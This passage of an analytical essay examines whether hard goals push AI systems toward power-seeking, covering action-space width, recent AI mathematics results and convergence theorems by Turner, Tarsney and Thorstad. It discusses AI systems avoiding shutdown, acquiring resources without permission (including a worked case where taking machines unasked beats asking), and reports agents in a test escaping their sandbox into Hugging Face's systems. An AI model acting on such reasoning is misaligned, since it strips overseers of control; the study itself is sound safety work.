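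Gillen doubts that the two stay separate in a system capable of original research. Researchers constantly notice that they lack something, work out where to find it, and use it. He thinks a system that has learned this pattern in thousands of settings would also apply it to a shortage of processors. He claims that any truly novel six-month project has more than ten parts that are less like the training data than the search for processors is. If the system can handle those parts, it should be able to handle the search.

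MacDermott says he can't refute this, but he isn't persuaded, because neural networks sometimes generalise in strange ways. For example, a language model may name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, although both answers depend on the same fact. What a model can do with its knowledge may depend on similar quirks. Gillen replies that particular facts may be hard to retrieve, but the general procedures for finding out what one needs to know would still work.

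Gillen's argument makes it likely that the system would notice the shortage and try to do something about it, but is less convincing about what the system would do. Asking the institute for processors also fits the pattern, and is much more common in records of how researchers behave. Gillen also admits that he has no good definition of "different from the training data". It would be more informative to train a system on many kinds of research obstacle, leave out every case involving scarce computing power, and then see which methods it tries when processors run out.

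Even if goal-directedness carries over, the system may still accept limits on how it pursues its goal. Barnett and Gillen say that powerful systems need not pursue outcomes by any means necessary, and that their argument allows for constraints. In the dialogue, Gillen agrees that a planner with a rule against acquiring more processors could exist and remain stable, though he expects developers to find it about as hard to instil the right constraints as the right goal. A later review of Soares's post compares such a system to a person who wants to finish a long project and also wants to act with integrity. If the desire for integrity is strong enough, the person will act on it when the two conflict. Claim 2 is compatible with this, so whether constraints hold under pressure falls under claim 5.

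## Checking whether a hard goal leads to new methods and a wider range of actions

Claim 3 says that a goal-directed system with a hard goal will use new methods and draw on a wide range of actions. A *new method* is a way of using actions that the people responsible for the system did not foresee. A *wide action space* contains many kinds of action, such as spending money, running experiments and writing to strangers. The two parts of the claim need separate arguments, because a system can invent new methods with very few kinds of action, and a system with many kinds of action can use them all exactly as people expected.

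The difference matters to someone judging a system because its developers can usually list the tools and accounts they have given it, and can remove some of them, but they can't list methods that nobody has foreseen.

### Whether known methods have really failed

The argument that a hard goal leads to new methods is that people have already tried the known methods and failed, so any method that succeeds must be new.

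The strength of this argument depends on how hard people have tried. Suppose the odds are even that known methods can solve some problem. If experts would have found such a solution 80 per cent of the time if one existed, their failure lowers the chance that it exists from 50 to about 17 per cent. If only a few people have looked, and would have found it 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent. A known method can also fail because it is too slow. A laboratory that tests a thousand compounds a day would need up to 2,700 years to test a billion. A much faster version of the same screening might find the treatment without any new idea.

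Recent results in mathematics show that whether an AI has found a new method can depend on what counts as new. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems, with arguments generated by an early version of its model Astra. One result was that some groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine according to certain rules, cannot be approximated, in a particular sense, by simpler ones. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, this amazed the Cambridge mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio until he studied the proof. He and his colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Another of the ten results relied on an argument that OpenAI had presented as the model's own but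 that came from a different 2016 paper.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a range of cases, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to real research. It can be hard to judge where a given solution belongs, the paper adds. Some results seem to contain more than a recombination. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to a conjecture about distances between points, which had been open since 1946. A week later, human researchers adapted its core technique to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports. This suggests the proof contained a method that others could use.

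For the argument about power, however, a method only has to be unforeseen, which is a much weaker requirement than originality. Both papers behind the result on groups had been in print for years, yet their combination still surprised a specialist. A supervisor would find it just as hard to prepare for a surprising combination of familiar steps as for a deep new idea. So finding that an AI system "only" recombined existing work does little to weaken this half of claim 3.

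Another weakness of the evidence is that we mostly see the successes. These show that systems sometimes solve hard problems in unforeseen ways, but not how often an obvious method that nobody had applied for long enough would also have solved them.

### When extra actions help

The argument for a wide action space is that if nobody can foresee what kinds of obstacle a system will meet, nobody can foresee what kinds of action will overcome them, so the system needs access to many kinds. Barnett and Gillen describe a fusion rocket designer who has to deal with a steel producer, test the steel, and renegotiate or switch suppliers if the tests go badly. A coding assistant may have to track down a strange hardware fault. A project may be short of money one month and of skills or other people's labour the next.

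This doesn't quite follow. A system that can combine a few general actions can deal with an unlimited variety of obstacles. Programmers, for example, write every kind of program by pressing the same hundred or so keys. Whether a system can overcome an obstacle depends on whether some combination of its available actions works, and how long that combination takes to find.

As an illustration, take the earlier task with 20 steps and 4 possible actions at each, but suppose only one of its 1.1 trillion plans works. Now suppose someone gives the system a fifth action, which opens a route with only 8 steps. There are 5^8 = 390,625 plans of that length, so the search is nearly three million times smaller. Even if the system doesn't know the route's length and tries every shorter plan first, it has to examine at most 488,280 plans.

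But if the fifth action doesn't make a shorter plan possible, the plan that works still has 20 steps and is now one of 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible plans. That is about 87 times as many plans to search as with four actions.

| Actions available | Steps in the shortest plan that works | Plans of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1.1 trillion |
| 5 | 8 | 390,625 |
| 5 | 17 | 763 billion |
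| 5 | 20 | 95 trillion |
| 104 | 5 | 12 billion |
| 104 | 6 | 1.3 trillion |

Adding one action makes the search smaller only if the new route has 17 steps or fewer. With a hundred extra actions, which is more like giving a system a web browser, the new route can have at most five steps. A wider action space therefore makes the search smaller only if it contains a shorter route, and the more actions are added, the shorter that route has to be.

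In the extreme case, the system could not reach the goal with its earlier methods and actions. For example, a system cannot calculate the value of a physical constant that nobody has measured. Barnett and Gillen point out that a system doing new science must notice when it lacks such a fact and then get it, by running an experiment if no textbook has the answer.

Real systems don't search blindly. A system that has learned which actions tend to be useful can ignore useless ones, so an extra tool slows its search far less than in the illustration. But what it has learned could also lead it to ignore a shortcut of a kind it has never used.

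### New methods with few kinds of action

The best-known example of a new method in a narrow action space comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which it won, was so unusual that some commentators at first took it for a mistake. The program had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. A player choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have made the move far more often than a human expert would. The move was new compared with human habits, but it didn't require any action that was unavailable to Lee.

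Go may seem too easy a case because its rules are fixed. Mathematics in 2026 is a better one, because Barnett and Gillen include proving Fermat's Last Theorem in their examples of hard tasks. A mathematical system can give its result as text or as a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with an internal version of the company's model, Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the formal proof has about 17 million lines, and that two organisations from the Lean community certified it within a day. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*,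 Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Since a human chose the approach, the case is better evidence of what a person and a model can do together than of what Claude would have done by itself.

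By OpenAI's account, its results from the previous month involved less human guidance. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups, after giving the model about 4,000 problems. The company said that nearly every paper came from one agent responding to one prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof at that point.

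Adamczewski and Bloom built a more controlled test for the research organisation Epoch AI. Their benchmark consists of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, the released version of OpenAI's model, solved two problems (3 per cent), and the four other systems solved none.

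These results show that a system can achieve some very hard goals by delivering only text or a formal proof, but not that it had few kinds of action available while it worked. A model that can search the literature, run code and direct copies of itself has a wider action space than one that only writes, even if both end by delivering a proof. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, took a large swarm of agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. It isn't clear which tools those agents could use, or which were available for the single-agent results in October.

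Other cases come closer to a narrow action space throughout. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that Meta said its model Muse Spark had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. The mathematicians could still look things up and try things out, though, so only the model had a narrow action space. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, without internet access or a calculator, according to the company's statements quoted in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. Olympiad problems are hard for almost everyone, but the people who set them already know the answers.

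Most attempts at open problems still fail. The two solved Erdős problems leave 66 unsolved, and OpenAI has not said which of its 4,000 problems the model failed to solve. The systems may have lacked an idea or a tool. We could find out which by running the same model on the same problems with and without more tools. If the extra tools made little difference, that would be good evidence that hard problems in mathematics don't favour a wide action space.

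Even a system that only writes text can have a lot of influence if people act on what they read. Lean can do much less in response to text than a person can, since it only accepts or rejects proofs and can't be persuaded. But it also doesn't check whether the theorem stated at the top of the file is the one people wanted, so the people who checked the Riemann proof used two independent tools to compare that statement with the standard one.

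### Obstacles outside the system

A narrow range of actions is enough in mathematics because the field is unusual. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* notes that it has precise rules and answers that are right or wrong, unlike "messier domains". Nearly everything a system needs to know is in the literature or follows from it, and outside events don't change the problem while the system is working on it.

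Barnett and Gillen expected even mathematics to involve other people, and suggested that a mathematical AI might have to invent a new formalism to explain complicated results to humans. The Riemann proof didn't need that step because Lean could check it. According to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human fully understands the proof yet. If the goal had been for mathematicians to understand why the hypothesis is true, the work would have had to include explaining it to them and answering their questions.

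The cancer project depends much more on the outside world. Thinking harder will not reveal whether a compound damages the liver if nobody has ever given it to an animal. People have to supply the animals, approve the protocol and run the test. If the only manufacturer of a reagent closes during the project, someone has to find a replacement. So the project as a whole needs many kinds of action.

A task can require a wide range of actions without the AI system having to take them all itself. The system could write "order the reagent from another manufacturer" and leave the rest to a laboratory manager. Evidence that a task requires a wide range of actions is therefore evidence about the team of people and machines that does it. The people who deploy the system mostly decide how those actions are divided within the team.

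### Who widens the action space

A system can widen the range of actions it uses by finding unforeseen uses for the ones it already has. In Barnett and Gillen's example, a system that is forbidden to make explicitly false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them, or by using technically correct definitions. Similarly, a developer may give a coding agent a command for installing software without noticing that the same command can send data to other computers. The agent's action space was already wide, and the developer was mistaken about it. In other cases, a system gains access it didn't have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as ETV Bharat also reports.

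The two parts of claim 3 are connected, because the better a system is at finding new methods, the less a developer can rely on a list of permitted actions to describe what the system can do. A narrow list gives protection when the actions have few possible effects, as with a proof checker, but much less when it includes something as flexible as running any command on a computer connected to the internet.

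The other way an AI system's range of actions can widen is for developers to grant it more access, and they have strong reasons to. An assistant that books a trip saves its user more time than one that explains how to book it. In its 2025 announcement *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI described a product that could browse websites, run code on its own virtual computer and, if the user connected them, read services such as email. It would ask for permission before actions with significant consequences, such as a purchase. The announcement shows what one developer offered, but not how much access people typically grant to agents or how often they read what they are approving. We would need those figures to say how wide action spaces have become in practice.

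Competition adds to the pressure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars of computing power on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems that includes Navier–Stokes, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. Extra computing power lets a system take more actions of the same kind without widening the range of actions available to it. But a company that responds to competition by spending millions on computing may well also respond by approving access to email or a laboratory, which would widen that range.

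If it is mostly developers who widen a system's range of actions, this half of claim 3 is true of many systems for reasons that have little to do with their goals. A model that pursues nothing very persistently can still have a purchasing account, because its owner wanted an assistant that could buy things. The claim is then a forecast about what companies will do, which is easier to check than a forecast about a system's plans because one can look at the permissions the system has been given.

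### What a narrow action space costs

One objection to limiting AI systems' actions for safety is that the limits make the systems less useful. Barnett and Gillen raise this objection to constraints that are too broad. Whether it is right depends on which of the four sources of difficulty makes the goal hard: rare success, length, opposition or a very high standard.

The reply is weak when success is rare. A system looking for a proof can check its own candidates, so it needs almost no access to the world. A system looking for a drug can't check its own candidates, but a single channel for sending compounds to a test queue and reading the results may be enough. That channel adds only one kind of action, so the system's range of actions stays narrow.

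Length alone doesn't support the reply either, since a proof can run to 17 million lines without calling for more kinds of action. A long task does call for more kinds of action when the world changes while it is under way. The time a manager must then spend because of the limit depends on how often the system needs something done in the outside world. If the cancer system needs ten purchases a week and she spends ten minutes on each, the limit takes less than two hours of her week. If it needs a thousand small decisions a day at a minute each, she would have to work nearly 17 hours a day, and her employer would soon be tempted to let the system decide for itself.

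A higher standard supports the reply only in some cases, because the system can sometimes meet the standard by searching longer with the actions it already has. But suppose the institute wants a treatment that removes every cancer cell, and its instruments can't detect the last few thousand. The project needs a new kind of measurement, and a system that can't request one will get stuck.

The reply is strongest when other agents oppose the goal. In Go, the rules bind both players equally, so being limited to legal moves did not put AlphaGo at a disadvantage. An attacker on a hospital's computer network follows no such rules. A defensive system that could only write reports would be nearly useless against an attacker who changes files within seconds. An effective system would need to disconnect machines and cancel passwords just as quickly. Even so, a developer can grant those powers over one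 network without giving the system a budget or the ability to hire people.

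## Checking whether a wider range of actions favours gaining power

A system that can buy equipment, open accounts or hire people can gain power in ways that a system limited to writing proofs can't. Claim 4 is that plans that gain power then have an advantage over plans that don't. Claim 5 is about whether the system would carry out those plans.

A wider range of actions doesn't automatically favour gaining power. A system that can buy machines can probably also pay a contractor to do the work, and hiring the contractor may be the better plan. The easiest way to see when gaining power is better is to calculate a simple case.

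### A production target

In a hypothetical example, a system has ten days to produce a set number of units. It can work directly, making 10 units a day, or spend five days acquiring machines and then make 40 units a day. If it tries to acquire the machines, there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody stops it and it produces nothing. Working directly therefore yields 100 units for certain, while acquiring machines yields 200 units with probability 0.8.

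| Target | Chance of success with direct work | Chance of success with acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| 80 units | 100% | 80% |
| 150 units | 0% | 80% |
| 250 units | 0% | 0% |

Gaining power helps only when the target exceeds 100, the most that direct work can produce. It is the only plan that can reach a target of 150, but it makes success less likely when the target is 80. Raising the target from 20 to 80 makes the goal harder but gives the system no reason to acquire machines. The machines also don't help when the target is above 200.

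Now suppose the system needs an insight instead, and each day of thinking has a 10 per cent chance of producing it. Having more machines doesn't raise that chance. A system that thinks for all ten days succeeds 65 per cent of the time. One that spends five days acquiring machines has only five left for thinking, and somebody may stop it, so it succeeds 33 per cent of the time. If the daily chance is only 1 per cent, the figures fall to 9.6 and 3.9 per cent, so acquiring machines is still the worse plan even though the goal is far harder.

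### When difficulty favours power

A hard goal favours gaining a resource only if the resource helps with whatever is holding up the work. In the cancer project, money helps a lot if there are two promising compounds but no funds to test them. It helps less if nobody knows what kind of compound to look for, though it might pay for people who could find out.

The investment also needs enough time to pay off. With the machines above, acquisition produces more than direct work only if the deadline is more than about 6.7 days away. In six days, direct work makes 60 units and acquisition makes at most 40. Long tasks therefore favour acquisition more than short ones, even with the same resource.

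With an all-or-nothing target of 150 units, acquisition is the best plan even if somebody would stop the system 99 per cent of the time, because direct work can't succeed at all. If every unit counted equally, acquisition would be worth 160 units on average against 100 for direct work, and would lose its advantage once the chance of being stopped passed 50 per cent. So a hard goal with a strict pass mark is especially likely to favour a risky bid for power. Giving credit for an honest report of failure reduces this pressure. If reporting that 150 units are out of reach counted as nine-tenths of a success, it would be a better plan than acquisition, which has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding.

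Gaining power without permission must also work better than gaining it with permission. Suppose the system can spend a day asking its manager for the machines and still have just enough time to make 160 units. She agrees half the time, and her agreement removes the risk. If she refuses, the system can still take the machines at the same 20 per cent risk. Asking first then raises the chance of success from 80 to 90 per cent. But if refusing makes her more watchful and raises the risk to 70 per cent, asking first succeeds only 65 per cent of the time, and the system does better to take the machines without asking. If only success matters, whether asking first is better depends on how people react after they refuse.

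The goal also affects how much power is useful. Making 150 units in five days takes machines that produce 30 a day, and larger machines help only if they provide a margin for error. An instruction to make as many units as possible has no such limit.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove a general result that resembles the 150-unit case. They divide the world into regions, and their agent assigns a value to the final state of each one. Some of its actions require resources. A *cheap lunch* is a plan that gathers resources in a region and eventually recovers any it uses, as solar panels return the energy it took to build them. If the agent doesn't care what happens to a region, a cheap lunch is available there, and the resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, then every optimal strategy gathers resources from that region. This remains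 true if the agent cares about the region a little, provided it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

A goal's difficulty affects whether the condition about doing better elsewhere holds. It fails for the 80-unit target, because direct work already achieves everything the agent wants, but holds for the 150-unit target. However, the model is deterministic, so it leaves out the chance of being stopped, and a cheap lunch by definition causes no lasting loss. The theorem also doesn't imply that agents will steal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect agents to trade for resources as long as trade brings in more than force does, though they doubt this would protect people from a machine much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

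### Preparing for surprises without controlling resources

A goal can also be hard because the agent doesn't know what will happen. Levinstein and Rushing argue that distant goals give an agent reason to seek goal robustness, a position from which it can reach its goal whatever happens. They argue that such goals don't necessarily give it reason to seek resource control, which is control over things and people that matter to humans.

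Near the end of a chess game, a player can often work out the exact moves that lead to checkmate. In the opening she can't, so she tries to control the centre, which helps against most of the moves her opponent might make. Similarly, someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home needs no special preparation, but a person who wants a job in technology in a few years doesn't know which companies will be hiring. A computer science degree is useful because it would suit many of them. Levinstein and Rushing allow for exceptions, such as a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success.

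But the most useful preparations sometimes bring less wealth or control than the alternatives. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems would accept ten million dollars if she only had to cross the street to get it, but she might not give up years of mathematics to get rich. Someone who wants a hundred thousand followers on Twitter could become famous for something else, pay people to follow them, write scathing posts, or take over the world and force people to follow them. It is hard to predict which plan would suit them best without knowing a good deal about them.

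Levinstein and Rushing also imagine an AI that wants to calculate π. It needs computing power, so it could try to seize chip factories and raw materials. But it might do better to make sure there is an economy that can produce chips, improve their design and recover from disasters.

The argument shows that a need for robustness doesn't imply a need to control resources, but it doesn't show that robust plans are usually harmless. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that the π-calculating AI might carry out a vast plan to seed the galaxy with engineered organisms that do the calculation. They also accept that takeover could be among the best options if a system saw humans as a threat to its survival, or needed large amounts of a material that humans need too. We often know something about a particular system's goal and the other ways it could reach that goal. For example, a coding agent with a project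 due on Friday can make its plan much more robust with a backup and a second test server, but owning a chip factory would add almost nothing.

### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Another approach is to ask what would be useful for most goals, so that one doesn't need to know which goal a system has. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do this for Markov decision processes, where a reward function gives each state a number. They define the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

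Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

- s is the state the agent is in, and R(s) is the reward for being there. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer affect it.
- γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.
- V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent gets from s if it follows the best policy.
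- E is the average over reward functions.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a reward per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A system that has been switched off stays in one state for ever, so its goal-agnostic power is the average value of one random number, 1/2. A system that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two random numbers.

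"Most" also has a special meaning here. Turner and colleagues take a reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many rearrangements favour each action. They say an action tends to be optimal if, for every starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the count with a small Pac-Man example that can end in three ways. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways.

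| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six orderings because two of the three endings are on that side. With 1,000 endings on the right and one on the left, all with different rewards, going right would be best in 1,000 of every 1,001 orderings.

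The theorem extends this reasoning to whole futures. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, identical once we relabel the states. Then, under some conditions about which states the agent can reach in other ways, the action with more futures tends to lead to more power and to be optimal. Turner and colleagues prove a related result for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Such agents tend not to stay for ever in any particular state if they could settle in others. Since a system that is switched off can't leave that state, they tend to avoid shutdown.

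Much of what counts as seeking power in this sense is harmless. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot crossing a room would tend to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. Their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. They conjecture that optimal policies will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

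Even within the model, the action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. Power is an average over goals, so an action that is much better for a few goals and slightly worse for the rest can lead to more power while being suboptimal for most goals.

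### From optimal policies to trained systems

Real systems rarely follow optimal policies, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if some rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If *n* rearrangements do this, and the sets of settings they produce don't overlap, then at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A.

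A program that maximises reward in Pac-Man is retargetable from death to survival. So is a program that picks one of the three endings at random, since it survives two times out of three under every setting. A program that always heads for the ghost is not retargetable in this way. The result depends little on goal-directedness, since even the random program, which pursues nothing, tends to keep its options open in this sense.

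Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores rooms and collects items such as keys and swords. DQN, an early deep-learning method, explores too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items can't direct it to anything outside. Go-Explore, a later method, is much better at finding the other rooms, so changing the rewards can change where the trained player goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will produce agents that seek power for most reward settings.

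If they are right, power-seeking increases with capability, which doesn't mean it increases with the difficulty of the goal. Their result also concerns the training process, which developers retarget by changing the reward. It covers what kinds of policy training would produce under different rewards, not how a finished model will respond to an offer of more money. Krakovna and Kramar also built on the original model in a 2023 paper on whether power-seeking is probable and predictive for trained agents.

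### Why the theorems support claim 4 only indirectly

All these counts change which outcomes are rewarded, but not how hard the goal is. Pac-Man, for example, can reach the cherry as easily as the apple. The theorems therefore support the idea that keeping options open is useful for many goals, but not that it becomes more useful as a goal gets harder.

A goal can be hard because few outcomes satisfy it, and such a goal is more likely to give a system reason to stay on. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes, one of which is being switched off. If a goal is satisfied by 500 of them, then half of all such goals can be satisfied by being switched off, and staying on is necessary only for the other half. If a goal is satisfied by just one outcome, staying on is necessary for 99.9 per cent of such goals.

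This model is still far from the production target example. It treats all endings as equally likely to be the goal, lets the system reach any of them with certainty, and leaves out the deadline, the cost of the machines and the chance of being stopped. Those details decided whether power was worth pursuing in the example, so only a model that included them could support claim 4 directly.

### Dreamland and rearranged rewards

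Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but argues that it doesn't support predictions of catastrophe. He distinguishes what is useful to agents from what they will pursue, and points out that an agent can seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. The theorem also concerns avoiding shutdown, which he thinks matters mainly once a system is already trying to disempower people. Following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, he adds that keeping options open might even be a reason not to disempower people, since disempowering them would leave fewer agents to interact with.

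He also describes a way to reverse the result, which is to replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures available everywhere else, so by the theorem agents tend to enter it. In the Pac-Man case, replacing death with ten dream states gives twelve possible endings, and the best one is in Dreamland in ten out of every twelve orderings, or 83 per cent.

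Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can reply that an intelligent agent would treat all the dream states as roughly the same, but then they have given up counting states, which was their reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

The second option seems better. The ten dream states should count as one outcome for the cancer system, because counting sheep in ten different ways still produces no treatment. A defender could propose counting only outcomes that differ in ways relevant to the goal, but that requires knowing what kinds of goal the system is likely to have, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to avoid that question. The reply supports the prediction for a system with a known goal in the outside world, but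 not for systems in general.

Thorstad's other main objection is that counting the ways to rearrange rewards doesn't show how likely each one is. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes somebody who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit a crime. Similarly, if training reliably gives an AI system values that favour shutdown, the system doesn't have those values by luck.

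This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability. Turner and colleagues themselves note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. A defender could plausibly reply that training is imprecise, so a system may end up with a goal somewhat different from the intended one. But the errors training makes are unlikely to resemble a random exchange of rewards among states. Estimating how many of the likely mistakes favour avoiding shutdown would require studying what training produces.

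The objection is weaker when the goal is known. If a system's goal is to produce 150 units, we can compare its plans directly, without considering rearrangements. Claim 4 can then be true of that system even if we can't infer other systems' goals from the count.

### What random goals can predict

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow examines what follows if we assume very little about what an artificial agent wants. He finds that random desires can bias an agent towards some kinds of choice, such as those that keep options open, but he doesn't think this supports a general tendency to seek power. A bias also allows many exceptions, as in the Pac-Man case, where a third of the orderings still favour death.

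Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more positive view using a different model. His agent makes a series of choices, some followed by chance events, and always maximises expected utility. Its goal is random, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it wants, no goal is ruled out in advance, and it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. A *prospect* is a list of the possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of prospects, and Tarsney makes this precise in four ways.

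| How position A gives more power than position B | How an agent with a random goal chooses |
|---|---|
| A offers every prospect that B does, and at least one more | It is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range of prospects in every direction | It chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers a relabelled copy of B's prospects, and at least one more | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| A extends a relabelled copy of B's range in every direction | It is more likely to choose A |

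Survival is an example of the first kind. Once an agent is destroyed, only one prospect remains. If it survives, it can usually get that same prospect by doing nothing, and it can get others as well. Money or computing power might extend an agent's range in every direction, though Tarsney says this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

Gallow objects that one can define power so that its usefulness follows trivially, for example as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but denies that this makes them uninteresting. The results imply, for instance, that an agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that extends its range of actions in every direction.

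However, real choices usually involve trade-offs. In the production example, acquiring machines makes it possible to produce 200 units but gives up the certainty of producing 80. Neither plan offers everything the other does, even after relabelling, so none of Tarsney's four relations ranks them.

He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. His proof uses a case with ten possible outcomes that bears directly on hard goals. In one position, an agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 25 per cent, leaving each of the others at about 8 per cent.

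| Goal | Success if the agent can rule out one outcome | Success if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Reach one good outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent with a goal that is easy to satisfy prefers the power to rule out an outcome, while an agent with a harder goal prefers the power to make a rare outcome more likely. We therefore can't assume that a harder goal makes an agent want more of every kind of power.

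### Agents close to absolute power

Tarsney thinks convergence predicts behaviour much better for agents with a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goal, an expected-utility maximiser could do no better than to have absolute power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of gaining such power has reason to pass it up only if its prospects are already very good without it, or if the attempt would set back its goal too much.

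The difficulty of a goal therefore affects how much a system can gain from power. A system with an 80-unit target is already certain to succeed, so even absolute power would not improve its chances. A system with a very hard goal starts with a poor chance of success, so it may have reason to accept large sacrifices or risks to gain power. But this applies only if near-absolute power is within reach. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, in which even the most powerful individuals face rivals and seeking power is often risky. In such a world, knowing that power is useful for many goals may not help much in predicting what an agent will do.

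Gaining power also doesn't always take it from somebody else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. If the cancer system gets permission to use idle processors, nobody loses much, but if it makes itself impossible to switch off, the institute loses its power to end the project.

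## Judging whether a system would seek power that would help it

A system may never carry out a plan that gains power, even if that plan is the best one for its goal. Claim 5 is that the system will carry it out, and to a harmful degree. Whether it does depends on the system's other goals, which plans it considers, and what it expects to happen if it tries to gain power.

### From useful to catastrophic

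Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence.

- *Goal Realization*: several things, such as money and power, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

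Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law and wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. Goal Realization concerns individual goals, while Goal Pursuit concerns agents, which usually have several. We therefore can't infer Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization without knowing how an agent weighs its goals against each other.

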